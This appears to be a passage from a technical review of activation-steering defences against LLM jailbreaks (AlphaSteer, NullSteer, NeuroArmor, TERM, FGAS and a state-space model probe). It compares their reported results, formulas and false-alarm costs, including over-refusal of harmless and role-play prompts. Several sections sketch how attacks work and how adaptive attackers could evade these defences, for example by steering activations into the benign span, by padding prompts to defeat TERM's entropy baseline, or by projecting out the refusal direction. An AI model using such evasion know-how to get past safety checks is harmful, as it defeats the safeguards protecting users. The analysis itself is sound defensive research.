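This remedy depends on knowing the wrappers beforehand, and the vector a real wrapper adds varies slightly each time. PAIR has no fixed wrapper to include. Its prompts have a low harmfulness reading in Llama-3.1-8B, but they might still have a component outside the benign span, because that reading measures only one direction and AlphaSteer's approximate null space contains thousands.

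### AlphaSteer in its own and other groups' tests

Sheng and colleagues report that AlphaSteer makes models much safer against a range of jailbreaks without reducing their general capabilities. Dang and colleagues, who developed a competing defence called TERM, list its results on the six attacks that both studies used. On Qwen2.5-7B, AlphaSteer blocked every prompt from four of them:

- AIM, a hand-written persona
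- AutoDAN
- Cipher, which encodes the request
- GCG

It also blocked 98% of ReNeLLM prompts and 95% of those from Jailbroken, a collection of different wrappers. These six attacks don't include PAIR, which was among the hardest for several other activation-based defences.

In the same comparison, Qwen2.5-7B with AlphaSteer refused 4.4% of XSTest's harmless questions, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.8% and Gemma-2-9B refused 20.8%. These rates don't isolate AlphaSteer's effect, because they include any refusals the models would have made without a defence. A constraint that leaves benign activations alone can't correct those refusals.

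*AlphaSteer*'s favourable trade-off did not fully carry over to another group's experiments. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), which describes a competing method that gives each token its own steering strength, reimplemented AlphaSteer to reduce toxic text from three models and measured toxicity and MMLU accuracy at different values of λ. AlphaSteer lost more accuracy for a given reduction in toxicity than the paper's own method, most clearly on Qwen 2.5 7B.

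These results come from a competitor and concern toxicity, not jailbreaks. The researchers also trained AlphaSteer on average activations instead of following the original recipe, although they say this made its results more reliable. Their other criticism, which applies to any use of AlphaSteer, is that the reason a particular prompt was steered is harder to work out. With a single strength per token, an operator can see which tokens triggered the steering, but AlphaSteer's edit depends on an estimated null space, an estimated refusal vector and a regression.

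Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, tested AlphaSteer and three other steering methods in a way that comes closer to the failures in the three-number example. They started with prompts that had drawn usable harmful answers from a model, choosing 50 for each of the four models in the test. For every prompt, a language model wrote 29 related ones:

- 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings
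- 5 benign prompts with the same structure but a harmless purpose
- 5 benign prompts that reused the alarming words

A precise defence should refuse the original prompt and its harmful variants, and answer the ten benign ones. Canesse and colleagues found that steering could cause severe over-refusal on the nearby benign prompts while barely changing MMLU scores, even with methods that blocked the harmful variants well.

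The finding makes sense for a null-space method. MMLU questions are plain and resemble much of a benign set, so the edit should be close to zero on them. A benign prompt structured like a jailbreak is more likely to have a component outside the benign span. Good MMLU scores are therefore weak evidence that a null-space edit works on the prompts it is most likely to get wrong.

### NullSteer and altered images

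Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models*, introduce NullSteer, which applies the same algebra to models that take both images and text. In the main attack they consider, a harmful text request accompanies an image whose pixels the attacker has altered to make the model comply. The attacker finds the alterations with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly adjusts the pixels to make a harmful answer more likely while keeping every change below a limit.

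The altered image acts as a wrapper. Recovery is easier to measure with an image than with text because the researchers can replace the altered image with an ordinary one and see how the model responds to the same request. If a defence removed only the effect of the alterations, the attack success rate should return to the rate for the ordinary image.

Zhu and colleagues tested three models with 110 harmful requests, under three limits on the pixel changes and with no limit. They edited layer 14 in the 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2-VL, and layer 20 in the two 13-billion-parameter models. The next table shows attack success rates averaged over the four settings. ASTRA is an earlier steering defence for such models.

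| Model | Ordinary image, no defence | Altered image, no defence | Altered image, ASTRA | Altered image, NullSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 24.6% | 48.6% | 11.7% | 9.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 13.6% | 54.3% | 10.4% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.0% | 71.5% | 11.2% | 9.5% |

NullSteer blocks most of the attacks, but the results don't look like recovery of the original request. On MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA, the attack success rate fell below the rate for requests paired with an ordinary image, so NullSteer must also be pushing the models toward refusing requests they would otherwise have answered. Qwen2-VL answered none of the requests when they were paired with an ordinary image, yet about one attack in ten still succeeded with NullSteer applied.

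NullSteer did better than ASTRA at every limit on every model, but only by about two percentage points on average, or roughly two requests out of 110. Because the gap is small and the tests share the same requests, it is weak evidence that the null-space constraint helps. The abstract's claim of an "average ASR reduction over 15%" on MiniGPT-4 seems to refer to this gap, since the drop from ASTRA's 11.7% to NullSteer's 9.8% is a relative reduction of 16%. The drop from the undefended model is about 39 percentage points. InDe-LLM's headline percentages could be misread in the same way.

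### An extra term with an uncertain sign

NullSteer adds a term to AlphaSteer's objective. For each harmful example, the researchers mask the most influential parts of the image and record how the activation changes:

change = activation with the full image − activation with the masked image

These changes form the columns of a matrix V, which represents what the altered image contributes. The full objective is

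‖Δ̃PM − R‖² + α‖Δ̃P‖² + β‖Δ̃PM − V‖²

As written, the last term pushes the edit toward the jailbreak, although Zhu and colleagues say that it discourages this. The term is smallest when the edit equals V, which would add the image's contribution a second time. To remove that contribution, the target would have to be −V.

The published solution doesn't match this objective either. Setting the derivative to zero gives

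Δ̃ = (R + βV)(PM)ᵀ [(1 + β)PM(PM)ᵀ + αPPᵀ]⁺

but the paper instead has PM(PM)ᵀ + (α + β)PPᵀ in the brackets. The researchers' code may differ from both formulas, so someone who implemented the paper from its equations might not get the same results.

The ablation results add to the uncertainty. On MiniGPT-4 with no limit on the pixel changes, the attack success rate was 7.32% with the full objective, 8.36% without the V term and 8.57% without the refusal term. The paper attributes most of the improvement to the refusal term, but the V term alone did nearly as well. If the code moved activations toward V, doing so should have strengthened the attack. Either the code uses the opposite sign, or a fairly wide range of edits disrupts these attacks. Damaged output is a less likely explanation, since the model's answers still scored as probable text on the paper's measure.

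### Attacks without altered pixels

Zhu and colleagues also tested NullSteer, built from images altered within the smallest limit, against other kinds of attack. The text-only attack, which they identify as GCG, is closest to the wrappers that InDe-LLM and AlphaSteer address. NullSteer cut its success rate from 58.2% to 8.2% on MiniGPT-4, from 92.7% to 13.5% on LLaVA and from 81.8% to 28.6% on Qwen2-VL. These reductions are large for a defence built only from altered images, and they suggest that image and text attacks affect the model in partly similar ways.

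Results were much weaker on some images that display the harmful request openly. On Qwen2-VL, NullSteer reduced the success rate of attacks that combined a generated picture with written text from 61.3% to 38.5%. For images with written text alone, the rate fell only from 38.8% to 32.5%. The null-space constraint is probably not the main cause, because ASTRA has no such constraint and its results on these images were almost the same. The constraint may still contribute, if a picture with writing on it looks like an ordinary input and less of its activation therefore lies outside the benign span.

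### How few benign examples NullSteer needs

NullSteer had little effect on ordinary image questions. On MMBench, a multiple-choice test, all three models scored slightly higher with NullSteer. On MM-Vet, which uses open questions, MiniGPT-4's score rose from 19.4 to 21.1, LLaVA's fell from 32.6 to 31.2 and Qwen2-VL's stayed at about 49. Scores on the harmless XSTest questions changed by less than one point. The edit added almost no time per token.

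The theory predicts no change for activations in the benign span, so these small differences must come from benign activations outside it, randomness in the answers, or both.

It is less clear that the null-space constraint is responsible. Zhu and colleagues varied the number of benign activations used to compute P and found that the scores stopped improving at about eight. Eight activations can span at most eight of the 5,120 dimensions in MiniGPT-4's and LLaVA's activations, so the constraint would still let the edit change at least 5,112 dimensions. A new benign prompt's activation would almost certainly have some component in those dimensions.

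Eight examples might be enough if benign activations share a large common part and the edit hardly responds to the rest. The regression used only 96 harmful examples, so the edit can respond to at most 96 directions out of thousands, and most benign prompts may have small components in those directions. In that case, the choice of harmful examples protects ordinary prompts as much as the guarantee does. The ablation doesn't include a comparison with the same regression without P at the same strength, so it doesn't show how much the constraint contributes.

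### Attacks that aim for the benign span

An attack that makes Ph close to zero disables a null-space defence, because the edit depends on h only through Ph. A well-informed attacker can therefore add a penalty on ‖Ph‖² to the usual attack objective and search for a prompt or image that obtains a harmful answer while keeping h close to the benign span.

Zhu and colleagues ran PGD attacks on MiniGPT-4 in which the attacker knew the steering vectors and strengths. When the attacker could change each pixel by up to 64 out of 255 brightness levels, this adaptive attack succeeded 19.3% of the time against NullSteer, compared with 49.1% against the undefended model. The ordinary attack succeeded 13.6% of the time at the same limit, so knowing the defence helped the attacker somewhat. NullSteer still did better than ASTRA.

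The paper doesn't describe a penalty on ‖Ph‖², so the experiment may not have tested the most direct way around the defence. An attack with this penalty should be easier with images than with text, because an attacker can adjust thousands of pixel values by tiny amounts but can change a text prompt only in whole tokens. A text attacker could instead keep rewriting the request in ordinary language, as PAIR does, until little of its activation lies outside the benign span.

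## How NeuroArmor and TERM decide on a correction for each prompt

NeuroArmor and TERM set a reference point for each prompt as it arrives. NeuroArmor compares the prompt with safer prompts on the same topic, while TERM compares the model's attention during the answer with its attention at the end of the prompt. SafeInt and AlphaSteer instead learn one formula in advance and apply it to every prompt. This works only if new wrappers shift activations in much the same way as those in the training examples.

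### Safe variants of the incoming prompt

*NeuroArmor* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) builds three "safe variants" of each prompt, meant to keep its topic but drop the request for harmful help. For a prompt about robbing a bank, the variants might ask for an analysis of the risks, an explanation of why a model should refuse, and a lawful alternative. The model processes the variants only to produce activations for comparison, and the user never sees them.

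The system first looks for the prompt in a stored bank of 1,725 topics taken from training jailbreaks. Only 18% of the test prompts had a match. For the rest, it shortens the prompt to 220 characters and checks the text for words such as "hack", "bomb" or "base64". If it finds one, it fills in templates to create variants that request a safety analysis, an explanation of a refusal and a defensive review. Otherwise, it uses templates that request a harmless paraphrase, a short direct answer and a clarification.

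This fallback does little to recover a hidden request. If the system keeps the first 220 characters, a role-play could easily fill all of them, and the variants would then describe the role-play rather than the request. A request rewritten in innocent language, as in PAIR, could also pass the keyword check.

### Deciding whether to intervene

NeuroArmor reads the last token of the prompt at the model's final layer. From pairs of harmful and safe prompts, Lin and colleagues compute a safety direction v of length one, which points from harmful activations toward safe ones. The position of a prompt x along it is c(x) = h·v, and the main measurement is the gap between the prompt and its variants b₁, b₂ and b₃:

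gap = |c(x) − mean of c(bₖ)|

Suppose the variants lie at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 and the prompt at −0.2. The gap is then 0.6. On Llama-3-8B, the detector treats a prompt as a severe outlier if its position is below −0.10 and its gap is above 0.077, so it would flag this one. The detector also measures the same gap using cosines, as well as the spread of the four activations. A one-class classifier, which learns what normal examples look like, combines all three measurements.

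The detector also scores the text for signs of obfuscation, attempts to bypass policy, and escalation over several turns. A high enough wrapper score and a high-risk keyword together trigger it, regardless of the activations. None of the published ablations removes these text rules, so it's unclear how much of the detection depends on activations.

### Moving the activation toward the variants

NeuroArmor leaves unflagged prompts alone. It sends flagged ones either to a refusal branch or to a "helpful recovery" branch, which is for harmless prompts that look suspicious. The paper describes the recovery branch less precisely than the refusal branch, which uses several edits to the last token's activation. If the activation points away from safety, one edit reverses that component:

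h′ = h − λ·c(x)·v

With λ = 1, this would be ordinary projection. The default is 1.25, which moves the example prompt from −0.2 to 0.05. Another edit pushes the activation along v and then blends it with μ, the mean activation of the safe variants:

h′ = (1 − β)(h + α‖h‖v) + βμ

The default β of 0.28 moves the pushed activation 28% of the way to μ. Activation consistency training uses the activations of the plain harmful request as its target, but μ comes from prompts that omit the harmful request. NeuroArmor therefore replaces the request with a safer one on a similar topic, at least when the variants describe the topic correctly.

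### NeuroArmor's results

Lin and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on 2,416 prompts from the nine attacks in the JBShield study and on 2,925 benign prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard. They counted any answer the system did not block as a successful attack, so they also had GPT-4 judge which answers were actually harmful. In the table, "constant steering" means adding the safety direction to every prompt.

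| Defence | Attacks not blocked | Harmful answers | Benign prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 25.7% | 30.3% |
| Constant steering | 23.9% | 18.3% | 33.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 26.6% | 17.0% | 9.6% |
| NeuroArmor | 1.6% | 0.9% | 22.1% |

Almost all the attacks that NeuroArmor missed were jailbreak prompts from social media, 8.7% of which got through, and PAIR prompts, 3.7% of which got through. It did less well on a separate set of attacks that build up over several turns, where the attack success rate fell from 83.7% to 13.8%.

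Nearly all the improvement on benign prompts came from OR-Bench-Hard. The undefended model refused 65.4% of the harmless questions in that benchmark, and with NeuroArmor it refused 47.8%. On the 250 safe XSTest questions, refusals rose from eight to ten.

The ablations show how much depends on the decision to intervene.

| Version | Attacks not blocked | Benign prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Full NeuroArmor | 1.6% | 22.1% |
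| Correction without the detector | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Detector without safe variants | 30.3% | 34.3% |
| Detector using only the projection | 6.0% | 50.8% |
| Correction using only the safety direction | 23.5% | 35.3% |

Without the detector, the correction blocked every benign prompt, so a low attack success rate does not show that the correction distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. The safe variants improved the detector substantially, even though most came from crude templates.

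Smaller differences in these ablations are less reliable. A version that only records the detector's decisions should behave exactly like the undefended model, but it let through 39.4% of attacks and blocked 33.4% of benign prompts. Removing any one of three edits raised the share of benign prompts blocked to between 35.4% and 35.5%. Such similar results suggest that something else also changed in those runs, perhaps the recovery branch.

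NeuroArmor took 1.20 times as long as the undefended model. Most of the extra time came from the passes that extract activations, and writing the answer took about as long as before. Scores on MMLU, mathematics and programming tests did not change because the detector never flagged any of their prompts.

Lin and colleagues also tested attacks designed to evade the detector. The strongest, which searched for suffixes that barely change the detector's measurements, succeeded 15.6% of the time on Llama-3-8B and 21.8% on Gemma-2-9B. These rates are roughly ten times those in the ordinary tests, so NeuroArmor's near-zero figures depend heavily on attackers not knowing about it.

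### TERM's entropy signal

TERM stands for Target-free Entropy-guided Residual Modulation. Dang and colleagues designed it to work without safe variants, a refusal direction or any other target for the activations. It monitors how widely each attention head spreads its attention over earlier tokens, using normalised entropy:

H = −(1/log K) · Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

K is the number of tokens, and pᵢ is the share of attention that token i gets. With four tokens, equal shares give an entropy H of 1, while shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 0.12. TERM averages H over all heads at one layer and over the most recent tokens.

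Some prompts naturally produce more diffuse attention than others. TERM therefore records the average for the last tokens of the prompt, H_base, and measures later changes from it:

d = H_now − H_base − δ

The margin δ allows for small increases. TERM then divides d by its recent typical size s and turns the result into an activation level η between 0 and 1, using the sigmoid function σ:

η = σ(20(d/s − 0.3))

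C = 0.5·C_previous + 0.5·η

The constants are those Dang and colleagues used for Llama-3.1-8B. The running average C, which starts at zero, controls the strength of the intervention.

With these constants, this strength works more like a switch, although TERM describes it as adaptive. η is 0.002 when d is zero and already 0.98 when d is positive and only half its recent typical size. The absolute size of the change in entropy hardly matters unless it is small enough for TERM's minimum value for s to take effect.

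### Reversing a layer's contribution

TERM takes the update that one chosen layer adds to the residual stream and multiplies it by a factor ω, for the most recent tokens only:

output = input + ω · update

ω = 1 − 9C, but never below −1

When C is zero, the layer works normally. Above C = 1/9, ω becomes negative, and TERM subtracts the update instead of adding it. At C = 2/9 and above, it subtracts the whole update. One step with η = 0.98 raises C from zero to 0.49, so full reversal can begin at the first token of the answer.

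For example, if the layer receives (2, 1) and its update is (1, −1), it normally outputs (3, 0). Full reversal subtracts the update instead of adding it, so the output is (1, 2). This calculation does not depend on what the user asks for.

The reversal is essential. When Dang and colleagues let ω fall only to zero, which removes the update without reversing it, Llama-3.1-8B blocked 41.7% of attacks, compared with 38.1% undefended and 97.0% with reversal. They don't explain why subtracting this update should lead to a refusal. In a later analysis, the intervention on average turned activations toward a separately computed refusal direction on GCG prompts and away from it on XSTest prompts.

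### TERM's results

The main tests covered seven attacks: GCG, AutoDAN, the AIM persona, encoded requests, multilingual requests, ReNeLLM and a mixed collection called Jailbroken. GPT-4o judged the answers. AdaSteer, the strongest of the seven rival defences, adjusts its steering to each prompt's position along rejection and harmfulness directions. Each cell gives the share of attacks blocked, then the average refusal rate on XSTest and OKTest, a similar set of harmless questions.

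| Model | No defence | AdaSteer | TERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.1% / 5.6% | 91.9% / 2.1% | 97.0% / 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4% / 5.0% | 91.7% / 8.9% | 98.4% / 0.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.3% / 13.7% | 85.9% / 7.2% | 89.3% / 6.8% |

TERM did best on both measures on all three models. In a separate comparison on six of the attacks, AlphaSteer blocked more than TERM on Gemma (99.3%, compared with 89.2%) and slightly more on Qwen, but it refused more XSTest questions on every model. With TERM, Llama ran at 94.3% of its normal speed, and accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell by 2.7 points on Llama and 3.8 on Qwen.

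The very low refusal rates may be somewhat optimistic. Among the settings tested on Llama, the main configuration had the lowest XSTest refusal rate, 1.2%, which suggests that the researchers tuned it on the same questions. Other values for the constants raised the rate to as much as 6.0%, and applying the reversal to the last 128 tokens instead of the last eight raised it to 15.6%.

The gains also varied widely between models. TERM raised the share of attacks blocked from 44.6% to 87.0% on Qwen3-1.7B, but only from 66.7% to 68.4% on Qwen3-8B. Of all attack prompts on Qwen3-14B, 15.9% succeeded only without TERM and 8.6% succeeded only with it. If TERM restored each request, it should rarely turn a refusal into a harmful answer.

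The seven attacks do not include PAIR, and Dang and colleagues leave adaptive and multi-turn attacks to future work. The formula for d suggests one possible adaptive attack. Because the attacker controls the end of the prompt, they could add text that makes attention there unusually diffuse. This would raise H_base and keep d negative during the answer, so TERM would hardly intervene.

### Why attack families can look scattered and still share a signal

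Dang and colleagues chose a method without a fixed target partly because of plots they made from Llama-3.1-8B. The seven attack families occupy several regions of these plots, and some overlap with benign prompts, including XSTest questions. Dang and colleagues describe the plots as qualitative and say the plots can't establish whether a shared safety direction exists.

Wu and colleagues seem to have found the opposite when developing SafeInt, since their classifiers trained on GCG prompts also recognised AutoDAN and DeepInception prompts. But the plots show only the three directions in which the data vary most, and a classifier can use any direction.

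Suppose two attack families lie at (−10, 1) and (10, 1), and two groups of benign prompts lie at (−10, −1) and (10, −1). The second number separates attacks from benign prompts perfectly, but the first varies more. A plot of only the direction of largest variation would therefore leave out the second number and show each attack family on top of a benign group, far from the other attack family.

The two groups also measured different things. Wu and colleagues used activations at the last token of the prompt, while each point in the TERM plots averages a layer's updates over up to eight steps of the answer. The plots also include encoded and multilingual attacks that Wu and colleagues left out of their classifier tests. The benign sets differed too, and XSTest questions are harder to tell from harmful requests than ordinary instructions.

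Evidence also suggests that the shared signal has limits. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024), probes trained on nine attacks and tested on a tenth typically averaged below 70% accuracy, and often did no better than guessing, except on a Mistral model without safety training. These probes were meant to capture the features that jailbreak a model, whereas SafeInt's classifiers only had to recognise the type of prompt. Different wrappers could leave similar traces in the activations but work in different ways.

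### Whether the request has to be recovered

TERM's results suggest that a defence can block many attacks without recovering the request. TERM doesn't use a representation of the plain request as a target, and it doesn't estimate whether the prompt is harmful. The model may still detect the harm by itself. Chua and colleagues found that, for some attacks, the harmfulness signal returns during the answer, which is when TERM intervenes. Reversing one layer's update might disrupt the compliant answer enough for the model to refuse on its own, but Dang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

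The entropy signal also doesn't identify jailbreaks reliably. In a monitoring test, the researchers set an alarm threshold on C so that at most 5% of benign training prompts would trigger it, and almost no attack prompts triggered it. This may be partly because C can also get close to its maximum on benign prompts. A version that learned from labelled examples whether high or low values indicate an attack caught 77% of attacks within 32 steps, but TERM doesn't use this version to intervene.

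The signal still matters for benign prompts. Without the comparison with H_base, TERM blocked 93.7% of attacks but refused 77.8% of harmless questions. Entropy is never negative, so without H_base and with a small margin, d would almost always be positive and the reversal would stay on throughout the answer. Constant reversal therefore seems to block both harmful and harmless requests, whereas intermittent reversal spares most harmless ones. It may do so because the reversal lasts longer on attacks, or because the same reversal affects harmful and harmless answers differently. A useful control would apply the reversal for the same number of steps at random times.

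The reversal could also score well by garbling the model's answers, since Dang and colleagues count an attack as blocked if the answer fails to serve the harmful goal. When they applied the reversal at Llama's last layer, it blocked at least 96% of attacks but also left at least 96% of XSTest questions without a useful answer. At layer 12, which the main tests used, harmless questions still got useful answers and the published examples of blocked attacks are clear refusals, so garbled answers probably don't explain the main results.

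## Whether benign prompts are left alone

A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so a defence must also be judged by its effect on harmless prompts. These fall into three groups, each testing something different.

### Three groups of harmless prompts

Ordinary benign prompts, such as maths problems and requests for recipes, show whether a defence damages a model's everyday work. Dangerous-sounding prompts, such as "What's a good way of stealing the show on stage?", are harmless but contain alarming words, so they show whether a defence reacts to single words. Wrapped benign prompts put a harmless request inside a role-play or template of the kind used in jailbreaks.

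Only tests on wrapped benign prompts can show whether a defence responds to the request or to the wrapper. A detector that fires on every role-play and on nothing else would catch every harmful role-play and raise no false alarms on recipes or the question about stealing the show, but it would also flag every harmless role-play. Results for wrapped harmful prompts are needed as well, because a detector that never fires would pass the benign test.

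Most of the defences in the earlier sections lack a clear result for harmless requests in jailbreak framings. SafeInt did not test them, FrameShield published no separate accuracy score for them, and InDe-LLM's abstract doesn't specify which benign inputs it used.

### A detector that fired on the wrapper

Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) did run this test in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*. Their main model was Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model, which carries information along the text in a running state instead of using attention. They also tested two transformers (Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B), the recurrent model RWKV-6, and Zamba2-7B, a hybrid of attention and state-space (Mamba) layers.

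The detector is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and fires if the result is above a threshold. The researchers trained a basic version on plain harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound dangerous. This version fired on 78% of harmless prompts of the same kind when they were wrapped in a jailbreak template. After the researchers added wrapped harmless prompts to the training data as negative examples, the rate fell to zero. The new probe still fired on every harmful prompt, plain or wrapped.

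The probe had never seen a template in training, so it may seem odd that it reacted to one. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose an activation has two numbers, with plain harmful prompts at (3, 0) and plain harmless ones at (0, 0), and suppose the template adds (1, 4) to either. One probe that separates the plain prompts is

score = h₁ + 0.5h₂, firing above 1.5

It gives plain harmful prompts 3 and plain harmless ones 0. But a wrapped benign prompt, at (1, 4), also gets 3, so the probe fires. Training could not have corrected this, because h₂ is zero in all the plain prompts and any weight on it works equally well. With wrapped prompts in the training data, the probe can learn

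score = h₁ − 0.25h₂

Now both kinds of harmful prompt get 3 and both kinds of harmless prompt get 0, so the template makes no difference. SafeInt's linear edit could not do this under the same constant-shift assumption, but a detector can, because it may treat plain and wrapped harmful prompts alike.

An unsuitable weight can also make the detector miss harmful prompts. If the weight on h₂ were −1, a wrapped harmful prompt at (4, 4) would score zero and get through. Something similar happened with RWKV-6, whose detector flagged every plain harmful prompt in one test but none of the same prompts inside the DAN persona.

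Before negative examples were added, the detectors for both transformers and for both places where activations were read in Zamba2 fired on 100% of wrapped benign prompts, compared with 78% for Falcon-Mamba. Adding negative examples solved the problem except at Zamba2's Mamba layers, where the detector still fired on all of them. At those layers, the defence added no refusals on unwrapped, dangerous-sounding prompts, so that test alone would have made the defence look harmless.

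The zero false-alarm rate measured for Falcon-Mamba is also uncertain. Bosco and Srinivasan generally used 200 harmful prompts and 100 harmless but dangerous-sounding ones per condition. If the wrapped test also had 100 harmless prompts, zero false alarms would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.7%, the upper end of the 95% interval. A probe that has learned to ignore one template may not ignore another, so the result applies mainly to wrappers like those in the training data.

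### Adding the harm direction and projecting it out

When the detector fires, the defence adds a direction to the output of selected layers for the whole answer:

y ← y + αû

Here y is the output a layer is about to add to the residual stream, and û is the difference of means between harmful and harmless prompts, scaled to unit length. Bosco and Srinivasan call û the refusal direction and show that it carries the harm signal that triggers refusal. They compared adding this direction with removing it on Falcon-Mamba, using 200 prompts for each test.

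| Change to the direction | Prompts | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add it | Wrapped harmful | 98.0% | 5.0% |
| Project it out | Wrapped harmful | 98.0% | 95.0% |
| Project it out | Plain harmful | 10.5% | 41.5% |

The wrapper in these tests was prefix injection, an instruction to begin the answer with compliant words. Projecting out the harm direction hardly helped because refusal depends on that component. This is clearest in the last row, where removing the component jailbroke the model without any wrapper.

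A defence based on projection has to remove the wrapper's contribution. Suppose a model refuses when its harm reading minus its wrapper reading is above 3. A plain harmful request with a harm reading of 5 and a wrapper reading of 0 has a difference of 5, so the model refuses. Adding a wrapper raises the wrapper reading to 3, which lowers the difference to 2, and the model answers. Projecting out the wrapper reading brings the difference back to 5, while projecting out the harm reading instead lowers it to −3 and makes refusal even less likely.

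Adding 4 to the harm reading also works, since it raises the wrapped request from 2 to 6. But it raises a plain harmless prompt from 0 to 4 as well, so the model refuses that too. Projecting out the wrapper would have left the harmless prompt at 0. A defence that adds harmfulness therefore depends heavily on its detector to decide which prompts to change. When Bosco and Srinivasan applied the addition to every prompt, Falcon-Mamba refused 86% of the harmless prompts that sound dangerous. With the detector, it refused 12%, the same as without a defence.

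The 5% figure holds only for short answers, as the researchers measured it over 64 tokens. Over 256 tokens, attack success was 17.5%, and only about a tenth of the answers were coherent. No other steering strength they tried gave both coherent text and a working defence at that length. They also found that steering did no better than returning a fixed refusal whenever the detector fired. The detector therefore provides most of the value here, and its false alarms matter more than the details of the steering.

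### What a 5% false alarm rate means

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are attacks. Its detector catches every attack and wrongly flags 5% of the 999,000 benign requests. That makes 49,950 false alarms, so the share of alarms that are correct is

1,000 / (1,000 + 49,950) ≈ 2%

The service interferes with about 50 harmless requests for every attack it stops. A 5% false alarm rate is realistic because RTV and FrameShield both use thresholds set at that rate. The next table varies the false alarm rate. Its middle row uses the detection rate from RTV's main test, in which RTV caught 81% of attacks at a 1% false alarm setting.

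| Benign requests flagged | Attacks caught | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | 49,950 | 2% |
| 1% | 810 | 9,990 | 7.5% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 999 | 50% |

If 0.1% of requests are attacks, about half the alarms would be false even with a detector that flags only one benign request in a thousand. A real service may see a higher or lower attack rate. With 5% of benign requests flagged, about 17% of alarms would be correct if 1% of requests were attacks, but only about 0.2% if 0.01% were.

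Small tests can't show that a detector's false-alarm rate is very low. A researcher would need to test about 3,000 benign prompts, with no false alarms, to show with 95% confidence that the detector flags fewer than one in 1,000. Many tests in this field use between 100 and 250 benign prompts.

The overall false alarm rate also depends on what people ask for. Suppose 1% of benign requests are role-plays, and a detector fires on 78% of those and on no other benign request. Its false alarm rate is only 0.78%, but in a million requests, of which one in a thousand is an attack, that is about 7,800 false alarms, or nearly eight for each attack. They all affect people who write fiction or play games with the model, and most of these people would find the model unusable for that purpose.

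A service could send flagged prompts to a slower second detector instead of refusing them. If the second detector also caught every attack and wrongly flagged only 5% of the first detector's false alarms, about 2,500 false alarms would remain, and 29% of the final alarms would be correct. This assumes the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, but two detectors that both respond to wrappers would tend to flag the same harmless role-plays.

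### Monitoring the feed-forward outputs

One way to reduce false alarms is to read a cleaner signal. Luo, Wei and Zhao (2026), in *Detecting What Queries Seek*, a paper from the ACL conference, propose a method called FGAS that reads the output of a layer's feed-forward network. This is the small network that the first section called the MLP. (The researchers are a different group from the Luo and colleagues who studied attention patterns.)

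Let h be the residual stream entering a layer, a what the layer's attention step adds to it, and f what the feed-forward network adds. Most detectors read h, which accumulates everything that earlier layers have added. FGAS reads f alone, before the addition. Its developers rely on an interpretation of feed-forward networks as a kind of memory:

f = Σ vⱼ · σ(kⱼ·(h + a))

Each vector kⱼ is a pattern to match, and vⱼ is the content the network adds when the pattern matches. The function σ is a smooth gate that lets strong matches through and weakens faint ones. The argument is that if a disguised request keeps its harmful meaning, it should match many of the same patterns as the plain request.

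The detector works as follows:

1. Average f over all the tokens of the prompt.
2. Subtract the overall mean, and keep only the 96 directions in which the calibration prompts vary most.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of the result to the average harmful prompt and to the average benign prompt.
4. If the harmful similarity minus the benign similarity reaches a threshold, add a refusal vector to the residual stream in one or more of the middle layers.

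On Qwen3-8B the threshold is 0.01, so a prompt with similarities of 0.30 and 0.25 would trigger the steering. The calibration set contains 505 harmful requests from AdvBench and 505 ordinary instructions from Alpaca.

Luo and colleagues tested FGAS on three models against five attacks, including ReNeLLM and CodeChameleon. The average share of attacks blocked rose from 66.4% to 97.8% on Phi4-mini, from 44.0% to 97.4% on Gemma-3-4B and from 44.0% to 98.0% on Qwen3-8B. CAST, an earlier method that also steers only flagged prompts but reads the residual stream, did about as well on the first two models and blocked 92.2% on Qwen3-8B. FGAS performed worse on Qwen3-8B when the researchers changed it only to read the residual stream, which is better evidence for reading activations elsewhere than the comparison with CAST.

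The theory is less convincing as an account of wrappers. The patterns kⱼ are matched against h + a, which already contains whatever attention has brought in from the wrapper. The average in step 1 also includes the wrapper's own tokens, which may far outnumber the request's. FGAS learned only from plain prompts, as did the probe that fired on 78% of wrapped benign prompts, so FGAS could make the same mistake. Luo and colleagues report no test that would reveal this. Adding wrapped benign prompts to the calibration set would take little effort.

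### What over-refusal benchmarks and general scores measure

The usual benchmarks cover the three groups of harmless prompts very unevenly.

| Group | Benchmarks | What they contain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | MMLU, GSM8K, MT-Bench, AlpacaEval | Exam questions, school maths, everyday instructions |
| Dangerous-sounding | XSTest, OKTest, OR-Bench-Hard | Harmless questions with alarming words or topics |
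| Wrapped benign | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts; benign variants in PatchBench | Harmless requests in jailbreak style or structure |

XSTest is the most common over-refusal benchmark, but many models now do well on it. Without a defence, Qwen3-8B answered 95.2% of its 250 safe prompts and Gemma-3-4B answered 97.2%. A change of one percentage point is two or three prompts. Falcon-Mamba with Bosco and Srinivasan's defence refused 12% of the safe XSTest prompts, but 46.3% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, a more demanding benchmark. The detector's false alarm rate on OR-Bench-Hard was 21%, so more than half of the refusals must have come from the model itself rather than the detector. Still, 21% is far above the detector's rate of zero on XSTest-style prompts, which it was trained on.

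Scoring rules also differ. Luo and colleagues count an XSTest answer as compliant unless GPT-4 judges it a full refusal, so an answer that lectures at length and then helps a little counts the same as a good one.

Luo and colleagues' results show that general benchmarks can miss over-refusal completely, and that tests for over-refusal can miss damage to the model in general. SCANS is another method that steers selectively.

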